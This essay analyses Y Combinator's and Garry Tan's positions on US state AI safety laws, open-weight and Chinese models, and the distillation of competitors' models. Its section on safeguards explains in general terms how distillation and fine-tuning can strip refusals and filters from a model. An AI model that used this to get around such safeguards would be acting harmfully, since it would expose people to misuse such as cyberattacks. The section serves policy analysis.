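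Geoff Ralston, Tan's predecessor at YC, supported SB 53 in July 2025, when the bill was somewhat stricter than the final law. He told Zeff that Congress should lead but that, with no serious federal action in sight, "states must step up". He called the bill a "thoughtful, well-structured example of state leadership".

Ralston and the network agree that Congress should set the rules. They disagree about what states should do in the meantime, which depends on whether delaying safety rules is worse than adding some compliance work. For a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans, Ralston has the better argument, because it creates almost no extra work for startups. His support also shows that running YC doesn't commit a person to the network's position, although he now runs an AI safety fund and so has his own professional interest.

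### The RAISE Act and the Illinois law

The network fought harder in New York. In June 2025, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have required large developers to write safety protocols and face penalties for violations. The network planned to spend more than $100,000 on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork against RAISE and other AI bills, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). In a memo to legislators, the network warned that teachers and domestic violence services could face legal trouble for using AI. The memo covered several bills, and this warning fits RAISE poorly because the act's duties fell on large developers rather than people who use AI.

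*Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the network's web page urging Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill, argued that the $100 million threshold counted a company's training costs over its entire life, so "every startup will eventually be covered". That doesn't follow, since most startups adapt or rent other companies' models and may never spend $100 million on training. The network had a better point about distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), saying the bill would cover a distilled model that cost only $5 million to produce. Although that is ten times YC's investment, a successful startup could raise it within a few years.

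Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul then proposed changes that would bring RAISE closer to SB 53, as AI companies and startups had been requesting. The bill also lost a requirement for outside audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes that loss to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. When Hochul signed the bill, the network thanked her in *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech", but complained that the law added to the patchwork.

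That complaint is weak, because matching New York's law to California's reduces the differences between states. Illinois followed the same model in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state template and finds that the new law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two. Another law firm's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), calls the result an emerging patchwork, partly because Illinois alone requires a yearly independent audit. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so this difference between states affects the largest laboratories but not startups.

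### Trump's order and the search for a national standard

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In *AIN Executive Order Statement*, the network applauded him for acting on what it called an "existential threat to Little Tech" and asked Congress to pass a national framework. Bellan (2025), in *Trump’s AI executive order promises ‘one rulebook’*, reported that legal experts and some of the startups the order was supposed to help expected court battles that could prolong the uncertainty. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a cautious startup would have to keep complying and pay a lawyer to follow the case while it waited for the courts.

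The network supports some regulation of AI models. Its platform, *AI Entrepreneurs Need Champions in Congress*, calls for a "reasonable, national standard" on what developers of base models must disclose, which is not far from SB 53. Wiener said in February 2026 that his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The network also wants Congress to protect developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully, much as YC's 2024 letter did, and SB 53 offers no such protection. Still, the two sides are closer on disclosure than their statements suggest, and they mainly disagree about whether states may act before Congress does and whether they may go beyond a federal standard afterwards.

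Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to find a compromise in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that their draft would have overridden state laws for three years and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither Tan nor YC is known to have taken a position on either proposal.

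Tan's view of a more drastic proposal from the legislators behind the three state laws is also unclear. In 2026, Wiener and his counterparts in New York and Illinois asked AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up, with outsiders verifying compliance. The proposal appears in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Tan no longer uses the e/acc label, whose supporters would probably reject the proposal, and his comments from 2024 don't address a voluntary agreement of this kind.

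### Little Tech PAC and Garry's List

YC has its own political action committee (PAC), Little Tech PAC, which gives money to candidates. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the PAC began the year with $116,660, received $80,000 from individuals, and made $113,000 in political contributions by 15 July, leaving $86,854. The filing doesn't itemize donations from earlier in the year, so it doesn't show whether Tan gave any of the money.

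The PAC gave $2,000 each to Cruz and Obernolte, who had both proposed limits on state AI laws. It gave the same amount to Jamie Raskin and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and $1,500 to Pramila Jayapal, a leading progressive. These look more like payments for access to both parties than endorsements of particular bills. The PAC's spending is also small compared with Andreessen Horowitz's contributions to political groups, which Gazetteer SF put at about $89 million as of April 2025. That is nearly 800 times what YC's PAC gave between January and mid-July 2026. The software company MindStudio says that YC also helped set up another group, the Little Tech Association.

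Garry's List, which Tan launched in February 2026, is his own nonprofit and has a PAC called Garry's List Action. It is separate from YC, but the two overlap in practice. When Tan interviewed Newsom in June, the audience in YC's building paid $50 or more a ticket, and the money went to the PAC. Gazetteer SF reports that the PAC worked against a San Francisco tax on companies with highly paid chief executives, which voters rejected that month, but gives no total for its spending. Tan has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars of his own money on politics, including $100,000 on the 2021 campaign to recall the city's district attorney. Most of the causes known so far are local, and no campaign by Garry's List on AI safety laws has been reported.

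### Whom "Little Tech" serves

David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, told Gazetteer SF that Tan earnestly believes in funding startups and staying out of their way, but that the Little Tech campaign "is not really about competition". He thinks it uses the language of antitrust to protect venture capitalists' chances to sell their companies to bigger ones. Gary Shapiro, head of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, denies that big and small technology companies are really at odds. He said "they agree on everything" outside a few narrow areas.

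Karpf's evidence comes from Andreessen Horowitz, which complains in its Little Tech agenda that regulators block large companies from buying startups. YC profits from such sales too. In his 2024 talk, Tan proudly mentioned that Thomson Reuters had bought Casetext, a YC company, for $600 million.

YC has also supported measures that the largest companies dislike. Besides Tan's 2024 requests and his testimony about Apple, YC has hosted Lina Khan, who pursued the technology giants as head of the Federal Trade Commission. Lowe spent years pressing for antitrust action against Google at his previous job. This is good evidence against Shapiro's claim that the two groups agree on nearly everything. It doesn't settle the dispute with Karpf, because rules that stop Apple or Google from favoring their own products make startups more valuable but don't prevent those companies from buying them. A better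 test would be whether Tan supports blocking large companies' purchases of startups, including those YC has funded, but no statement by him on that has surfaced.

If Little Tech advocates were mainly concerned about the burden on small companies, they would probably worry most about AI laws that apply to those companies. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, the companies whose power Tan says he fears. Startups are more likely to be affected by rules on how people use AI. For example, a company that sells hiring software may have to comply with a state law on algorithmic discrimination, and one that offers a mental health chatbot may face rules on protecting children.

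The American Innovators Network has opposed some state rules on the use of AI. The 2025 pause would have covered many of them, and in October 2025 the network welcomed Newsom's veto of AB 1064, a California bill on children and chatbots. Yet its platform would let states keep their authority over harms from the use of AI while Congress took over regulating models. That would leave small companies with 50 sets of rules on use but free the largest developers from separate state rules on models. The network could answer that punishing harmful uses after the fact costs a startup less than requiring paperwork in advance. This is true of some laws, but a state can also require paperwork from companies that use AI.

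Laws on frontier models could still hurt a YC startup indirectly, by making the models it builds on more expensive or harder to get. SB 53 is much less likely to do this than SB 1047 was, because it doesn't prohibit a release and its maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue.

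## Open-weight models, distillation and small startups

Tan's case for open-weight models starts from his belief that AI lets a few people build what used to take a large company. If he is right, the price and availability of models matter to a startup about as much as wages and hiring once did.

### Growth and very small teams

In March 2025 Tan said AI had written about 95 percent of the code at a quarter of the companies in YC's winter 2025 batch. He also said the batch was growing 10 percent a week. People challenged the growth claim, and a correction limited it to that batch.

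The limit is important because weekly growth compounds. A company growing 10 percent a week would have about 3.1 times its original revenue after 12 weeks, about the length of a YC program, and about 142 times after 52 weeks. A startup earning $2,000 a month would reach about $6,300 by the end of the program, which might take only a few new customers. At the same pace, it would reach about $284,000 a month after a year. So the figure is believable for very young companies, but it is weak evidence of how they will do later.

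Tan gave a wider range in an undated interview with Mixergy, a website for entrepreneurs. He said Y Combinator startups used to increase their revenue by 2 to 4 percent a week and now managed 10 to 20 percent. He attributed this to customers who once put off replacing their software but now see a demonstration and ask, "When can you start?" Stronger demand doesn't show that small teams can do more. A startup whose sales grow that fast might well use the money to hire.

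His claims about productivity are more relevant, and much larger. In March 2026 he said that he had raised his own output about 400-fold by managing AI agents instead of writing code line by line. In August he extended the figure to anyone using agents, saying that they may now equal 400 of themselves from nine months earlier, according to Z Potentials' *喝点VC｜YC总裁Garry Tan：不要追热点* (2026), a Chinese account of his conversation with the Andreessen Horowitz partner Anish Acharya. He also said that a single text file of instructions can be an employee, because it turns a job that someone once did well into a process that AI can repeat.

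A 400-fold gain would let a person finish a working year of 250 days in about five hours. That is conceivable if output means lines of code, but running a company also involves other work. Suppose a founder spends half the week programming and the other half with customers and investors. If only programming becomes 400 times faster, the same work takes just over half a week. The founder gets about twice as much done, and further improvements in coding would make almost no difference.

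Tan seems to accept something like this for the economy as a whole. He told Acharya that AI would change things more slowly than people expect, because governments, large companies and society have inertia, and that the full transformation might take 20 years. This fits his claims about startups, since a new company has no old procedures to replace. He did not offer this forecast about institutions as an estimate of how soon AI could become dangerous.

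### Price, control and independence

A company that replaces employees with AI agents has a small payroll and a large bill for models. A five-person startup that pays $20,000 a month for a closed model spends $240,000 a year, nearly half of YC's $500,000 investment. If it could run an open-weight model for a quarter of that, it would save $180,000 a year, enough to hire someone. Downloading the weights is usually free, but the startup still has to own or rent the computers that run them.

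Open weights also give a startup more control. It can fine-tune the model for its own product, keep customers' data on its own machines, and continue using a working version after the developer has moved on to another. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that companies have built on open models "precisely because they can control them" and that restrictions would hurt these companies more than the frontier laboratories.

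The third advantage, independence from a few suppliers, is the closest to Tan's older complaints about big technology companies. In *The New Octopus*, an essay for Garry's List, Tan compares today's platforms to the Southern Pacific Railroad, the model for the monopoly in Frank Norris's 1901 novel *The Octopus*. He warns that a platform's owner can shut out a startup "before it ever exists". He proposes open APIs (the interfaces through which one company's software uses another's), products that work together, and fair placement. An open-weight model offers more protection than any of these, because a startup that has the weights no longer needs the owner's permission to use them.

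In 2024 Tan asked lawmakers to favor open-source models. By mid-2026, supporting open-source models mostly meant defending Chinese ones. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. American companies were already turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper and nearly as good.

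Reliance on Chinese models complicates the argument about independence. Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 30 July that he was concerned about "American companies increasingly relying on Chinese AI models". His letter, *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), presents this reliance as the product of a deliberate Chinese strategy. Moonshot can't take back weights that a startup has already downloaded, so the startup is safer than it would be with a closed Chinese service. But the startup still depends on Moonshot for the next version, and if it always uses the cheapest model, it may be replacing one small group of suppliers with another.

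### The letters of July 2026

The Little Tech Association, a new group that represents startups, wrote to Trump, Lutnick and the White House science chief Michael Kratsios in late July. Nearly 200 companies signed, about as many as in a single YC batch. The signers included YC itself and the privacy company Proton. They asked the administration to use targeted safeguards rather than cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* called the letters the first coordinated effort of their kind by Silicon Valley's wider startup community.

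YC signed the letters as a company, and Tan has made no known separate statement about them. The Capitol Forum's *Harry Godfrey* names Godfrey as the association's founder and executive director. He told reporters he wanted "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". Suhail Doshi, a founder who belongs to the association, predicted that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and added, "It's great for Anthropic."

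A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation" and said nobody had seriously discussed a blanket one, but the startups still had reason to worry. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively have required Americans to get a license to use their models. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee security. Although narrower than a ban, this requirement could have had nearly the same effect on many startups, because a five-person company can hardly guarantee the security of a model it didn't train.

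Doshi's prediction is probably too strong. Companies in the United States and Europe publish open-weight models too, and a startup could have switched to one of those or paid for a closed model. Some startups would have shut down because their prices depended on a cheap, very capable model, while others would have become less profitable. Nobody has published figures showing how many belong in each group.

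The association also argued that a ban would not stop the models from spreading. This is a good objection to a ban meant to keep dangerous abilities out of attackers' hands, since attackers can download the weights abroad or ignore the law. It is a weaker answer to Cotton, because companies that obeyed the ban would reduce American dependence on Chinese models even if the rest of the world kept using them.

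YC signed a second, broader letter dated 24 July. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Andreessen Horowitz among the other early signers, so large companies supported it too. NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run open models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organizing the letter and counts 235 signers by early August, including Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

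OpenAI's signature is surprising because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios also noted that closed-model companies stand to benefit if officials scrutinize their open competitors, though the warnings could still be right.

### "I would do nothing"

To distill a stronger model, a company sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to make those answers more probable. The company doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

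In July 2026, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to train Kimi K3. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Two days later, at YC's Demo Day, where startups present to investors, Tan told CNBC that he "would do nothing" about the distillation.

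Tan argued that open models give more people access to AI, while companies can still charge a premium for the best closed models. He also pointed out that those closed models were trained on other people's work. 商傳媒's *Y Combinator執行長呼籲AI模型開放 反對監管打擊「提煉」行為* (2026), a Taiwanese report on his remarks, adds that he wanted people to treat frontier models as a public good because they draw on public human knowledge. He thought that a crackdown on distillation would hurt the whole AI ecosystem and that laboratories should protect their lead through pricing. Tan was also speaking for most of the startups presenting at that Demo Day, since 149 of the 196 worked on AI or machine learning.

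Tan went further here than the letter YC had signed in July, which called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" instead of sweeping restrictions on useful techniques. A lab suing a company for breach of contract would fit that description. Tan has also mentioned an "American distillation regime" without explaining it. He may have meant that American startups should be free to distill American models, or that the government should license the practice. Either would require changing or waiving the current rules, which is hard to reconcile with doing nothing.

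### Broken terms and lost revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A company that accepts those terms and then trains a rival has broken a promise, whatever the law says about copyright. Tan's point about training data is a partial answer, because laboratories that trained on books and websites without asking the authors are in a poor position to object when others learn from their products without permission. But the laboratories had no contract with many of those authors, as they do with a customer who opens an account. If the laboratories wronged the authors, the natural remedy is to pay the authors, who gain nothing when Alibaba copies the models.

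The idea of a public good doesn't settle this either. To economists, a public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Published weights come close to that definition, but a closed model doesn't, because its developer can refuse customers and every answer takes computing power that someone has to pay for. Tan's argument is better read as a moral claim that people should share what they build from common knowledge. That claim would also apply to many other products, including the software that YC's startups sell.

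Anthropic has counted 151 million exchanges with its models (each a prompt and the model's reply) that it links to Alibaba. If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, the number suggests organized collection, but it doesn't show how many replies Alibaba used in training or how much they improved its models. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had described distillation to the US government as a national security threat. But distillation may be only one of several reasons Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models.

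Tan's advice about pricing looks weak against collection on this scale. If each exchange cost two cents, 151 million of them would cost about $3 million, far less than training a frontier model. To raise that to $100 million, Anthropic would have to charge about 66 cents an exchange, and YC's startups would have to pay that too. If Tan meant that laboratories should cut prices until copies are no longer attractive, startups would gain, but the laboratories would have less money for the next model.

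Tan's claim that frontier models keep a premium is a better answer to the commercial objection. Customers with hard problems may pay well for a model that is only a few months ahead, but how much this protects a laboratory depends on the length of its lead. If a model costs $1 billion to train and earns an extra $100 million a month until a copy appears, the laboratory needs a ten-month lead to recover the training cost. Tan did not estimate the lead, and Kimi K3's coding results suggest that it can be short.

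Laboratories can also try to stop distillation without government action, by limiting suspicious accounts or withholding the details most useful for training. Semafor reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought technology could help solve the problem, even though his company had been pressing Washington to act. Anthropic's count shows that it can detect at least some of the collection, though perhaps only after much of it has happened. If such defenses work, Tan's advice to the government is more reasonable, because laboratories could enforce their own terms.

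### Safeguards in distilled models

Anthropic's other objection is that its safeguards don't carry over to distilled models. A closed model's developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters on its servers to look for abuse. The filters are not part of the answers, so another model can't learn them by distillation. Refusals appear in the answers, but whoever collects the data can remove them before training. The new model may then gain much of the original's ability to write attack code, for example, without learning to refuse requests for it.

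The distilling company could add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, users can run the model without filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. The same is true of open-weight models made without distillation, which is why open-source developers had objected to SB 1047's rule on releasing dangerous models. Ending distillation would therefore not remove this danger, though it might delay it until other developers built equally capable models on their own.

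None of Tan's reported reasons for doing nothing answers this objection. Access, price and the origin of the training data all concern who should benefit from AI, but a cheap model that helps someone attack a hospital is just as dangerous if its developer copied it fairly. Tan's claims about productivity strengthen the objection, because if AI lets one founder do the work of hundreds, it may do something similar for one hacker. In May 2024 he said AI likely posed risks of bioterrorism and cyberattacks, but he has not explained how those risks affect his view of distillation.

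The Open Source Initiative offers a reply that Tan could use. Anyone, including American security researchers, can examine and test published weights, and restrictions would make Chinese models harder for Americans to study while leaving them available to everyone else. Such access is an advantage over a closed foreign model, because defenders can learn what attackers can do with an open one. But this testing comes after release, when a model found to be dangerous can no longer be recalled.
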